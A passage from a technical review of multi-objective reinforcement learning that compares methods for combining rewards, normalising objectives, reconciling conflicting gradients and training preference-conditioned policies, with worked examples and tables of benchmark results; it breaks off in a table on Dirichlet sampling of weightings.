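The complete method worked well on a hard task, and D3PO also outperformed its baselines on standard benchmarks. But these results don't establish that cancellation was the problem, because the version that normalises before combining also cancels opposing advantages, yet it closed about half of the humanoid gap.

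### Four versions on walking humanoids

Huang and colleagues directly compared the points at which the objectives can be combined. They trained a simulated G1 humanoid to walk in a given direction while following a user's weighting of five style objectives: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The walking reward had a fixed weight that the user could not change. Besides the three versions above, they tested PCGrad, a form of gradient surgery that edits conflicting gradients before adding them. They trained each version for 1.2 billion steps with three seeds.

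#### Measuring the response to a weight

Huang and colleagues test whether a particular weight controls the behaviour it is meant to control, which hypervolume and expected utility don't measure. They raise one objective's weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced settings, splitting the remaining weight equally among the other four. At each setting they record the average score for every objective, scaled from 0 to 1. They then calculate four quantities.

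- Responsiveness (Self-PRR in the paper) is the average slope of an objective's score as its own weight rises.
- Leakage (Cross-PRR) is the average size of the slopes for the other objectives over the same sweep.
- Selectivity is average responsiveness divided by average leakage.
- Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight comes with the higher score. Random ordering would give about 0.5.

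Because the settings are evenly spaced, the average slope is the difference between the last and first scores divided by 0.9, and the intermediate scores don't affect it. A policy that improves steadily can therefore have the same responsiveness as one that jumps halfway through. Rank accuracy uses the settings in between, but it ignores the size of the changes.

Some leakage is correct behaviour. The delivery robot's speed and energy saving conflict, so a user who asks for much more of one should get less of the other. If the robot's returns are divided by 10, an ideal policy goes from (0.1, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.1) as the weight on speed rises, and its responsiveness and leakage are both 1.

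#### Results in two frameworks

The study used two independently written training systems for simulated humanoids, ProtoMotions and MimicKit. PCGrad ran only in ProtoMotions.

| Framework and measure | Rewards | Advantages | Clipped losses | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions: hypervolume | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| Expected utility | 0.763 | 0.568 | 0.572 | 0.558 |
| Responsiveness | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
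| Leakage | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Selectivity | 1.61 | 2.16 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Walking task | 0.761 | 0.409 | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit: hypervolume | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.290 | – |
| Expected utility | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.771 | – |
| Responsiveness | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.500 | – |
| Leakage | 0.402 | 0.350 | 0.352 | – |
| Selectivity | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.42 | – |
| Walking task | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.858 | – |

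In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards gave about three times the hypervolume and twice the responsiveness of the other versions. In MimicKit, it gave the lowest hypervolume. It produced more leakage than the other versions in both frameworks, and again in a MimicKit variant where the target direction changed during the walk.

Huang and colleagues suggest that combining the objectives early gives a wide range of behaviour, while keeping them apart for longer gives more precise control. In the ProtoMotions results, however, the versions that combine later may simply have learned less. They scored barely half as well on the walking task, whose weight was the same in every case, and had lower expected utility. On smoothness, their responsiveness was between 0.007 and 0.027, compared with 0.165 when combining rewards, and their rank accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.61, close to chance. A policy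 that responds weakly to every weight has less chance to let a change in one weight affect the other objectives.

Combining advantages and combining clipped losses gave nearly identical results in both frameworks. These two versions differ only in separate clipping, the step that D3PO relies on. The large gap in ProtoMotions was between using one critic for the combined reward and using a separate critic for each objective. Those versions would also be equal if the critics were exact, so the gap probably comes from how well the critics learned or how the code scaled their outputs. The study doesn't isolate the cause, and the two frameworks also differ in robot, motion data, optimisation and reward processing.

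A smaller test in a driving simulator with nine objectives gave a third ranking. Combining advantages had the highest expected utility, 0.634, compared with 0.608 for combining rewards and 0.586 for combining clipped losses. Responsiveness was very low for all three methods, at most 0.026. The reported variation covers repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so the test is weak evidence about the methods.

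### Scale and what a weight means

So far, the weights have applied to rewards in their original units. Many implementations rescale each objective first, which changes what the weights do.

Suppose the speed returns in a batch have a standard deviation of 1 and the energy returns have a standard deviation of 10. With equal weights and no rescaling, energy saving accounts for most of the variation in the weighted return and so has most of the influence on the actor. A common remedy is to divide each objective's returns by their standard deviation. But this has the same effect as changing the weights from 1/2 each to 1/2 for speed and 1/20 for energy saving, which become 10/11 and 1/11 when rescaled to sum to one.

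Separate rescaling is an improvement only if it fits what the user meant by the weights. If the weights are an exchange rate between units of reward, as in the delivery robot's weighted return, rescaling changes the user's request, so a robot given equal weights would act like Fast instead of Balanced. If the units are arbitrary and the user wanted both objectives to influence learning equally, the objectives should be rescaled.

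#### Budgets of influence

An earlier method took the second meaning literally and used no weights. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) noted in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that engineers find it hard to choose weights for quantities as different as task completion, power consumption and motor wear. Their method, MO-MPO, instead sets a limit εₖ on how far each objective k may move the policy. Each update has three steps.

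1. Learn a separate action value Qₖ for each objective.
2. For each objective, find the action probabilities that improve Qₖ the most while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy within εₖ. The solution is proportional to π(a | s) · exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ), and the algorithm adjusts ηₖ to meet the budget.
3. Train one new policy to imitate all of these distributions at once, with a limit on its total change.

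Suppose that in one state the robot accelerates half the time. A budget of about 0.02 lets the speed objective raise that probability to 0.60, and a budget of about 0.005 lets the energy-saving objective lower it to 0.45. If the limit on total change allows it, the new policy is the average, 0.525. Equal budgets of about 0.02 would give 0.60 and 0.40, which average to the original 0.50. Multiplying every energy reward by 1,000 doesn't change these probabilities, because ηₖ grows by the same factor.

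The relative sizes of the budgets express the preference, and an objective with a budget of zero has no influence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that varying the budgets traced out the Pareto front on a standard test problem, and that the method outperformed weighted rewards on several simulated and real robot tasks. But a set of budgets does not correspond to any particular weighting of returns, and every new trade-off required another training run. Also, because an objective's influence does not depend on the scale of its rewards, an objective that the robot's actions hardly affect still uses its whole budget.

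#### The case for normalising each reward separately

The question of where to combine the objectives also arises in GRPO, a critic-free method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, practitioners usually add them up and then normalise the total.

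In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding rewards before normalising them discards useful distinctions. Suppose a language model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the normalised advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now succeeds at both objectives. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer wins on both. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the overall size of the advantages stable.

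Liu and colleagues also consider three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages, but with equal weights it doesn't, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero. Normalising the rewards separately preserves more distinctions than normalising their total, but not when the normalised rewards cancel like this.

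In tool-use experiments, averaged over five runs, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%. On the AIME mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to give short answers reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It also exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. A version of GRPO that only omitted the division by the standard deviation never learned the required format on the tool-use task.

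Changing the weights had less effect than expected. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on answer length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it clearly increased only at 0.25. They argue that short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model satisfies the length reward almost regardless of its weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the effect of the weights more predictable. With GDPO, it also raised the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 57.7%, but more answers were over-long.

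Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens once a model has almost mastered an objective. The remaining differences between answers are mostly random, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes them as large as any other signal. In the paper's example with four answers, random differences of 0.05 become 1.41, close to the 1.73 given to a real improvement on the other objective, and the ranking of two answers flips.

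To fix this, they weight each reward by its standard deviation relative to its mean, so a nearly constant reward loses influence. This added less than 3% to the time per training step. In their tests on a newer version of the tool benchmark, GDPO beat GRPO with the smaller model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but lost with the larger one, 35.6% to 36.3%. Adding the new weights raised GDPO's scores to 34.0% with the smaller model and 36.6% with the larger. These gains are small, and because the weights change with the state of training, they move the policy away from any fixed trade-off the user may have asked for.

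#### The proof that normalisation changes the weighting

*MO-GRPO* (2025), an earlier method that normalises objectives separately, gave them all equal coefficients and left unequal preferences for later work. A policy conditioned on the user's weighting must handle unequal preferences, because that weighting is supposed to select the behaviour.

Rownak and colleagues train their hybrid-truck controller in rounds of 48 simulated trips that share the same driving route and the same randomly chosen weighting of the objectives. At every time step, the algorithm computes each trip's weighted return from that point on, subtracts the group average and divides by the group's spread. The trips must share a weighting because the group average replaces the critic's prediction, and returns under different weightings would not be comparable.

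Since all objectives share one divisor, this leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the algorithm normalises each objective first, with spread sₖ, the advantage becomes a positive multiple of the one for a different weighting:

w̃ₖ = (wₖ / sₖ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ / sⱼ)

This calculation produced 10/11 and 1/11. Rownak and colleagues prove that if all the spreads differ, the only weightings that stay unchanged are those that put all the weight on one objective. They also prove that no weight changes by more than a factor of the largest spread divided by the smallest.

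The distortion also changes during training, because the spreads depend on the current policy. If training reduced the speed spread from 1 to 0.1, the effective weight on speed would rise from 10/11 to 100/101, although the user's request had not changed. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids this drift. Rownak and colleagues scale their six costs with fixed reference values before training, so their weights keep the same meaning throughout training.

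When normalisation was moved ahead of the weighting, the controller's behaviour varied little with the user's preference, and the controller ended trips with the battery charge up to 0.3 percentage points above the permitted range. It was retrained only once for this test, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* recommends the opposite for learned multipliers, which is to normalise each signal separately and then apply the multipliers. If GRPO normalises the combined signal, raising one multiplier also changes the divisor for the reward and every other limit. Within one group this affects only the size of the update, but divisors differ between groups, so it can change how much each group counts. Normalising separately led to better adherence to the limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, though Girgis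 and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original objective.

The two recommendations are compatible because the multipliers in the work by Girgis and colleagues adjust to offset the effect of normalisation, while weights supplied by a user do not. If normalisation weakens a limit's influence, the policy breaks the limit more often and the limit's multiplier rises to compensate. The algebra doesn't depend on groups, so the same distortion arises in actor-critic methods that normalise each objective's advantages before weighting them, as MOPPO and D3PO do.

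## Updates that improve every objective at once

With fixed weights, a training step may lower one return as long as it raises the others by enough. To avoid such steps, some methods compute a separate policy gradient for each objective, then look for a change to the policy that raises every return at once. These gradients often conflict, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* found on simulated control tasks.

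Suppose the delivery robot's policy has only two parameters. At some point in training, the gradient of the speed return is g₁ = (1, 0) and the gradient of the energy return is g₂ = (−2, 1). A small step in direction d changes return k by about the step size times the dot product gₖ · d. The equal-weight average of the two gradients is (−0.5, 0.5), and its dot products with g₁ and g₂ are −0.5 and 1.5. A small step in that direction would save energy but make the robot slower.

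### The shortest combination of gradients

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive a better direction from the requirement that the objective that gains least should gain as much as possible:

maximise over d: min over objectives k of gₖ · d − ½‖d‖²

The last term stops the step from growing without limit. The derivation has four steps.

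1. The smallest of several numbers equals their lowest weighted average. The minimum over objectives is therefore the minimum of (Σₖ λₖgₖ) · d over all weightings λ. The algorithm chooses λ, which has nothing to do with the user's weighting w.
2. Swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the answer unchanged, because the expression is concave in d and linear in λ.
3. For a fixed λ, the best d is the combined gradient Σₖ λₖgₖ itself, and the expression then equals half its squared length.
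4. The remaining problem is to find the λ that makes the combined gradient as short as possible.

This is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri developed for optimisation in general. For the robot, a weight of a on speed gives the combined gradient (3a − 2, 1 − a). Its squared length is (3a − 2)² + (1 − a)², which is smallest when 20a − 14 = 0. The weights are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, and the direction is (0.1, 0.3). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.1, so both returns rise by the same amount.

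The weighted averages of the gradients g₁ and g₂ form a line segment, and MGDA picks the point d on it that is closest to the origin. For both objectives, gₖ · d is then at least ‖d‖², so unless d is zero, a small enough step along d improves both.

MGDA still takes a weighted sum of gradients, but it recalculates the weights at each step. In this example, any weight on speed between 2/3 and 5/7 would improve both objectives.

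### PCGrad's projection

PCGrad leaves gradients alone unless they conflict. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, give the rule for two objectives. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds the results:

g̃₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and the same with the indices swapped. For the robot, g₁ · g₂ = −2, ‖g₁‖² = 1 and ‖g₂‖² = 5. The speed gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), and the energy gradient becomes (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (0.2, 1.4), which raises speed by 0.2 and energy saving by 1.0 per unit of step size.

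With two conflicting objectives, PCGrad's gains are proportional to the squared lengths of the gradients, so the objective with the longer gradient gains more. MGDA equalises the gains in the units the designers chose. If they measured energy saving in units ten times smaller, the energy gradient would become (−20, 10). MGDA would then improve speed ten times as much as energy saving, measured in the original units, while PCGrad would favour energy saving even more than before. With either rule, the designers still have to decide what a unit of each objective is worth.

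### Where these updates stop

MGDA stops when the shortest combination of gradients has length zero. The policy is then Pareto-stationary, meaning that some weighting λ makes the gradients cancel, so no small change improves every objective to first order. Real training only gets close to this condition, so theorems use a tolerance ε. A policy is ε-Pareto-stationary if the squared length of the shortest combination is at most ε.

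Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse is false, because gradients describe only small changes. Suppose the robot chooses between Balanced, which returns (7, 7), and the clumsy policy, which returns (6, 5), using a softmax, the usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities. If it picks the clumsy policy 99% of the time, the squared length of the speed gradient is only about 0.0002, so the robot passes the stationarity test at ε = 0.001 even though Balanced is better on both objectives. A policy also counts as stationary if one objective's gradient is zero, even when another objective could still improve without making the others worse.

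Stationarity also doesn't determine the trade-off. With exact gradients and small enough steps, no return ever falls, so the end point depends on where training starts. The robot can reach only the part of the front between (8, 5) and (6, 7.5) if it starts from a policy that returns (6, 5), and only the part between (10, 1) and (9, 3) if it starts from a wasteful fast policy that returns (9, 1). It can't reach Balanced from the fast policy because that would mean giving up speed, and a user who wanted Balanced would have no way to specify it.

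### What theorems guarantee for actor-critic versions

Zhou, Hairi and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, brought MGDA to actor-critic learning with an algorithm called MOAC. In each round, the actor uses a vector critic to compute one gradient per objective. The algorithm finds the minimum-norm weights λ̂ₜ for these gradients and blends them with the previous weights:

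λₜ = (1 − ηₜ)λₜ₋₁ + ηₜλ̂ₜ

The blending is used because noise in the gradient estimates biases the minimum-norm step. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter and two objectives whose true gradients are both 1, so the correct step is also 1. The estimate of the first gradient is exact, while the estimate of the second is 3 or −1 with equal probability, which is right on average. When the second estimate is 3, the shortest combination is 1. When it is −1, the two estimates have opposite signs and the shortest combination is 0. The average step is therefore 0.5. An equal-weight average would give 2 or 0, which averages to the correct 1.

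The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards, smooth objectives and a critic that is linear in fixed features, and that the agent keeps revisiting every state under any policy. MOAC then needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy that is ε-Pareto-stationary up to an error that depends on how well the linear critic can fit the true values. This matches the best known order for a single objective. The bound doesn't grow with the number of objectives, whereas earlier bounds for general multi-objective optimisation grew in proportion to that number or to its cube.

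However, the guarantee depends on the weights changing less over time. If ηₜ is always 1, so that MOAC uses the minimum-norm weights, one term of the error bound never shrinks. The best rate comes from ηₜ = 1/t². With that schedule, the weights from the first batch make up half of λₜ at the end of training, and those from the first two batches make up two thirds. Zhou and colleagues also note that weights fixed in advance reach the same rate. They prefer moving weights because these help explore the Pareto front, but the theorem doesn't measure exploration.

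The main experiment used logs from the short-video app Kuaishou, with seven signals such as clicks, likes and watch time. MOAC beat a copy of the logged recommendation policy on six of the seven, losing only on forwards. On everything except dislikes, it also beat a version that kept the weights from its first iteration. This supports updating the weights, though weights from one batch are a weak substitute for carefully chosen ones. Some signals are also very rare. The data contain 254,940 clicks but only 203 follows, so the 10% gain on follows is based on few events.

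Following the minimum-norm direction more closely requires more data. Wang and colleagues study several tasks that share states and actions but have their own rewards and dynamics, again with linear critics. Their algorithm has two versions. MTAC-CA refines the weights many times before each policy update, using two independent samples at each refinement to avoid the bias from squaring a noisy estimate. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples per task, and its direction stays within about ε of the exact one, apart from critic error. MTAC-FC updates the weights once per round and needs only 1/ε³, but it has no guarantee that its distance from the exact direction shrinks. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, MTAC-CA needs 100,000 samples and MTAC-FC needs 1,000. On MT10, a benchmark of ten robot manipulation tasks, they report that MTAC-CA did better than methods with fixed weights.

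### Steering towards a requested weighting

MOCHA, the algorithm of Hairi and colleagues, adds the weighted Chebyshev formula to MOAC so that a user can aim for different stationary points. At each step, it chooses λ to minimise

(squared length of the combined gradient) − u Σₖ λₖwₖ(Iₖ − Jₖ)

where I is an estimated ideal point and u balances the two terms. The combined gradient includes the user's weights as well as λ. The second term moves weight towards objectives with a large weighted gap.

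Suppose the robot has w = (0.8, 0.2) and has reached a mixture of 80% Fast and 20% Balanced, which returns (9.4, 2.2). This mixture is on the front, so MGDA would stop. With the ideal point at (10, 10), the weighted gaps are 0.48 for speed and 1.56 for energy saving. MOCHA therefore puts more weight on energy saving, which moves the robot towards the Chebyshev solution at (8.5, 4).

Despite this example, the theory doesn't show that the end point matches w. It guarantees only ε-Pareto stationarity, again with about 1/ε² samples. If MOCHA used MOAC's schedule of 1/t², the number of updates in the bound would grow with 1/w²ₘᵢₙ, where wₘᵢₙ is the smallest of the user's weights. To remove this dependence, Hairi and colleagues multiply the schedule by w²ₘᵢₙ. If the smallest weight is 0.05, λ then moves less than 0.5% of the way from its starting values during training. With equal starting values,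 the algorithm is almost a plain weighted sum with the user's weights.

On the Kuaishou data, MOCHA scored highest on clicks, likes and watch time when the weights were 0.4 for watch time, 0.2 each for clicks, likes and comments, and zero for dislikes. It barely led on likes, with 1.329 against 1.328 for a method that optimises watch time within limits. On comments it scored 4% worse than the copy of the logged policy. With all the weight on a single signal, MOCHA covered a wider range of outcomes than SDMGrad, another multi-gradient method. The theorem requires every weight to be positive, so it does not apply to either test.

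Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *PMGDA*, constrain MGDA's search to steer it to the point that matches a stated preference. All of these methods produce one policy per training run. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, instead train a single preference-conditioned policy with multi-gradient updates. They add a regulariser that ties the policy's results to the requested weighting, prove that training converges, and report better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives.

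*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose team includes all four of the same authors, shows how such a tie can work. It puts the weighting in a language model's prompt and defines two goals. One is the usual weighted return. The other penalises the squared distance between the average reward vector and the weighting once that distance exceeds a tolerance. For w = (0.8, 0.2), the target is average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. A minimum-norm step combines the two goals, so the algorithm has only two gradients to reconcile, however many objectives there are.

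In a small test where an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, a single model trained this way closely followed the requested weightings. Separate PPO agents trained on weighted sums mostly ended up favouring one activity, which fits the tendency of weighted sums to produce extreme solutions and switch abruptly between them as the weights change.

Treating the weights as target rewards can make the update zero even when the model could still improve on both rewards. If the targets are (0.8, 0.2) and the rewards are (0.88, 0.22), both rewards are 10% above target. The second goal's gradient then points in exactly the opposite direction to the first's, so the shortest combination of the two is zero. A wider tolerance doesn't help in the formula as published. Within the tolerance the second gradient is zero, so the minimum-norm rule gives it all the weight and the update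 is still zero.

### ORPG and separately clipped objectives

ORPG combines gradients to train language models on two rewards. Like GRPO, it has no learned critic, but it clips each reward's objective separately. It then treats conflicting and compatible gradients differently.

When the gradients conflict and neither reward has priority, ORPG uses PCGrad's projection. When one reward has priority, ORPG keeps that reward's gradient unchanged and projects only the other. This protects the priority objective but can harm the other. If speed is the robot's priority, the update is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which raises speed by 1 but lowers energy saving by 1.

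When the gradients agree, ORPG reduces the dominance of the longer one. It blends their sum with a reference in which each gradient is scaled to the square root of its length, then rescales the result to the length of the original sum. The blend is stronger when the gradients point in similar directions. In the default setting, if one gradient is four times as long as the other and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the ratio of their contributions falls from 4 to about 3.6.

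Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps, with three runs of each version. In the first task, reward models scored its answers for usefulness and harmlessness. The second task rewarded answers to mathematics problems for being correct and for being short, with correctness taking priority.

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness | Maths accuracy | Maths answer length (tokens) |
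|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| Plain sum of the separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.04% | 2,400 |
| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 66.15% | 2,448 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 65.46% | 2,457 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.66% | 2,554 |

On the first task, nearly all of the gain over the plain sum came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. No conflicts occurred in the runs that used the plain sum or projection alone, so these two rules were identical in practice, and the small differences between their scores are random variation. Conflicts appeared only late in training, and only in the versions with rebalancing.

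In mathematics, the plain sum beat GRPO by more than five percentage points, so most of ORPG's lead over GRPO must come from something that all four separate-gradient versions share, such as comparing lengths only among correct answers. Full ORPG was 0.6 points more accurate than the plain sum but wrote longer answers. On a hypervolume measure that combines accuracy and length, it scored 0.523, compared with 0.524 for the plain sum and 0.527 for projection only. Every separate-gradient version roughly preserved the original model's accuracy of 65.52% while using far fewer than its 3,165 tokens per answer.

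### Comparison with a plain weighted sum

A weighted sum needs one backward pass, however many objectives it includes. Exact multi-gradient methods need one pass per objective and have to store each gradient. In Fang and colleagues' method, combining two gradients takes only a few vector operations, but each gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The method of He and colleagues avoids the extra passes by choosing the weights from clipped advantages instead of full gradients, which lets them fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 graphics card. It minimises an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient, so the resulting step is not guaranteed to improve both objectives.

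Noise also biases the minimum-norm weights. Limiting this bias takes larger batches, repeated sampling or slow blending of new weights into old ones, but slow blending leaves the weights nearly fixed.

If a user has stated a weighting, avoiding harm to every objective can also slow progress towards what the user asked for. With equal weights and equal step lengths, the plain average in the robot example raises the weighted return by 0.71 per unit of distance, compared with 0.42 for PCGrad and 0.32 for MGDA. The plain-average step reduces speed, but the user accepted that loss by choosing the weights. There is little evidence that conflict handling makes up for its slower progress on the weighted return. On Huang and colleagues' walking humanoids, for example, PCGrad did no better than adding the clipped losses.

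Multi-gradient updates make more sense when nobody has agreed on a weighting and the starting policy is already acceptable. An operator who wants to improve a working recommendation system without making any group of users worse off has a reason to accept slower progress. This holds only if the batches are large enough for the operator to tell from the estimated gradients which changes help every group.

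## Training one policy for every weighting

A conditioned policy lets an operator wait until after training to choose a weighting, which helps when good weights are hard to find in advance. In motion tracking for animated characters and robots, for example, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) point out in *AMOR* that good weights are difficult to find because rewards for accuracy and low energy use can conflict.

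### The training loop

A conditioned actor-critic agent repeats four steps.

1. Draw a weighting w at random.
2. Run an episode with w as an input to the policy, and record the state, action and reward vector at each step.
3. Train the critic, which also receives w, to predict the return on each objective.
4. Compute each action's advantage on each objective, take the weighted sum with w, and update the actor.

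Real implementations collect many episodes with different weightings before each update. After training, the user supplies the weighting w and, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues note, can change it during an episode.

The loop maximises the second version of expected utility, which scores the policy by what it earns at each weighting. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) introduced the PPO version of this loop, MOPPO, in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that if one network can represent the best policy for every weighting, that network is optimal regardless of how often the loop draws each weighting. If it can't, how often each weighting is drawn affects which users get a good policy.

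All the episodes update the same parameters, so whatever the network learns at w = 0.7 also changes its behaviour at w = 0.8.

### How the weighting enters the network

The simplest design appends the weighting to the state. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark about allocating a city's resources. The weighting can then only shift each unit's threshold in the first layer, and later layers have to learn how it should change the response to the state. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that appending the weighting complicates learning as the state and the weighting get longer.

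Terekhov and Gulcehre tried three other designs. In the table, φ and σ are simple nonlinear functions, and σ outputs numbers between 0 and 1.

| Design | How the state s and the weighting w combine |
|---|---|
| Merge network | σ(W₁s + b₁) multiplied, unit by unit, by σ(W₂w + b₂) |
| Multi-body network | Σₖ wₖ φ(Wₖs + bₖ), with a separate first layer for each objective |
| Hypernetwork | A second network reads w and outputs the parameters of the policy's last layer |

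In a merge network, the weighting strengthens or weakens features of the state. For example, when the weighting favors speed, a delivery robot could ignore a feature that tracks its remaining battery charge.

The multi-body network blends features and then processes them further. Terekhov and Gulcehre first tried blending the final outputs of one head per objective, but this wasn't expressive enough. Blending outputs would be enough for a single choice among Fast, Balanced and Frugal, because each option's weighted return is linear in w. Over a longer task, an action's value also depends on what the policy does later, which changes with w, so the value is no longer linear in w.

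They tested the designs on *Minecart*, where a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel, and on *Reacher*, where a robot arm has four targets. The table shows averages over five runs for versions whose actor and critic share most of their layers, and for a Q-learning agent that uses the envelope backup.

| Design | *Minecart* hypervolume | *Minecart* expected utility | *Reacher* hypervolume (tens of millions) | *Reacher* expected utility |
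|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-body | 132.7 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 19.09 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.9 | 0.18 | 2.45 | 17.34 |
| Merge | 84.2 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 21.73 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 104.7 | 0.34 | 2.73 | 19.78 |

The merge network came last on *Minecart* and first on *Reacher*, although its lead on *Reacher* is uncertain because results varied so much between runs. On *Minecart*, envelope Q-learning had the highest expected utility but not the highest hypervolume. Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute part of their hypervolume advantage to testing randomised policies, which cover the front more densely. They didn't test the simplest design, which appends the weighting to the state.

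PPO clearly outperformed A2C on *Minecart*, but the two differed in how they controlled entropy as well as in their loss functions. With a fixed entropy bonus of 0.001, all 12 PPO configurations collapsed, while a bonus of 0.01 worked well. Terekhov and Gulcehre replaced the fixed bonus with a learned multiplier that steers the policy's randomness along a planned schedule. They used it only for PPO, because it made PPO more reliable but didn't work well with A2C.

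Later work moved to harder tasks. D3PO, from *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, handles continuous actions and up to nine objectives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues kept MOPPO but built faster software for it, because slow toolkits had limited most experiments to simple tasks and short training runs. Jiang and colleagues used a graph neural network to process the state. On large allocation problems, this raised hypervolume substantially, but each objective followed its weight somewhat less closely.

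#### Generating the whole policy

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the hypernetwork to all of the policy's parameters. Given a weighting, the policy's parameters are

θ(w) = (1 − m) θ₁ + m h(w)

where h is the hypernetwork, θ₁ is an ordinary set of parameters that all weightings share, and m sets the mix. Training adjusts h and θ₁ together.

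The argument for this design is that a single network has to compromise between weightings, while a hypernetwork can give each weighting its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that their model has a higher capacity than PD-MORL, an earlier conditioned agent. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of functions can fit random labels. They also compared hypervolume on five simulated robots, averaged over six runs. The units differ from row to row.

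| Robot | Pareto set learning | PD-MORL | Pareto set learning without θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5.36 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.92 | 5.89 | 4.65 |
| Ant | 8.63 | 7.48 | 1.39 |
| Swimmer | 3.22 | 3.21 | 2.11 |
| Hopper | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.83 |

Pareto set learning has a clear lead only on Ant. The last column also casts doubt on capacity as the explanation. A hypernetwork's final layer normally adds a constant to each output, and those constants can replace θ₁. Removing θ₁ therefore hardly changes which policies the model can represent, yet it reduced hypervolume on Ant by 84%. The shared parameters must help mainly by making training more stable, which is the reason Liu and colleagues give for including them.

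Generating every parameter also requires a large hypernetwork. If its last hidden layer has 100 units, a policy with 11,150 parameters needs more than a million weights in the output layer alone. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) avoids this by generating policies from a much smaller space. Its method, Hyper-MORL, had the best overall performance and the fewest trainable parameters among the three algorithms tested on seven robot tasks.

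#### A random input in place of the weighting

A policy can also be conditioned on random numbers instead of a weighting. In *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanazawa and Gupta (2023) give the policy a latent variable c, a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent draws a new c for each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm scores each one by how its return vector compares with the others and adds a bonus for being different from them. It sets negative totals to zero, then makes each episode's actions more likely in proportion to its total.

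The score doesn't use a weighted sum, so the method can find deterministic policies like Brisk, which no weighting selects. But the user can't tell in advance which trade-off a value of c will produce, so they have to run the policy with many values, compare the returns and keep the value that gives the best trade-off.

### Which weightings to train on

Most of these agents draw weightings uniformly. The Dirichlet distribution is a family of alternatives, with a density proportional to

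w₁^(κ−1) · w₂^(κ−1) · … 

with one factor per objective. At κ = 1 it is uniform. Smaller values of κ favour the corners, where one objective has most of the weight, and larger values favour equal weights. Using a different κ for each objective shifts the draws towards particular objectives.

| κ | Two objectives: draws with both weights above 1/3 | Five objectives: draws with one weight above 0.8 |
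|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 8% |
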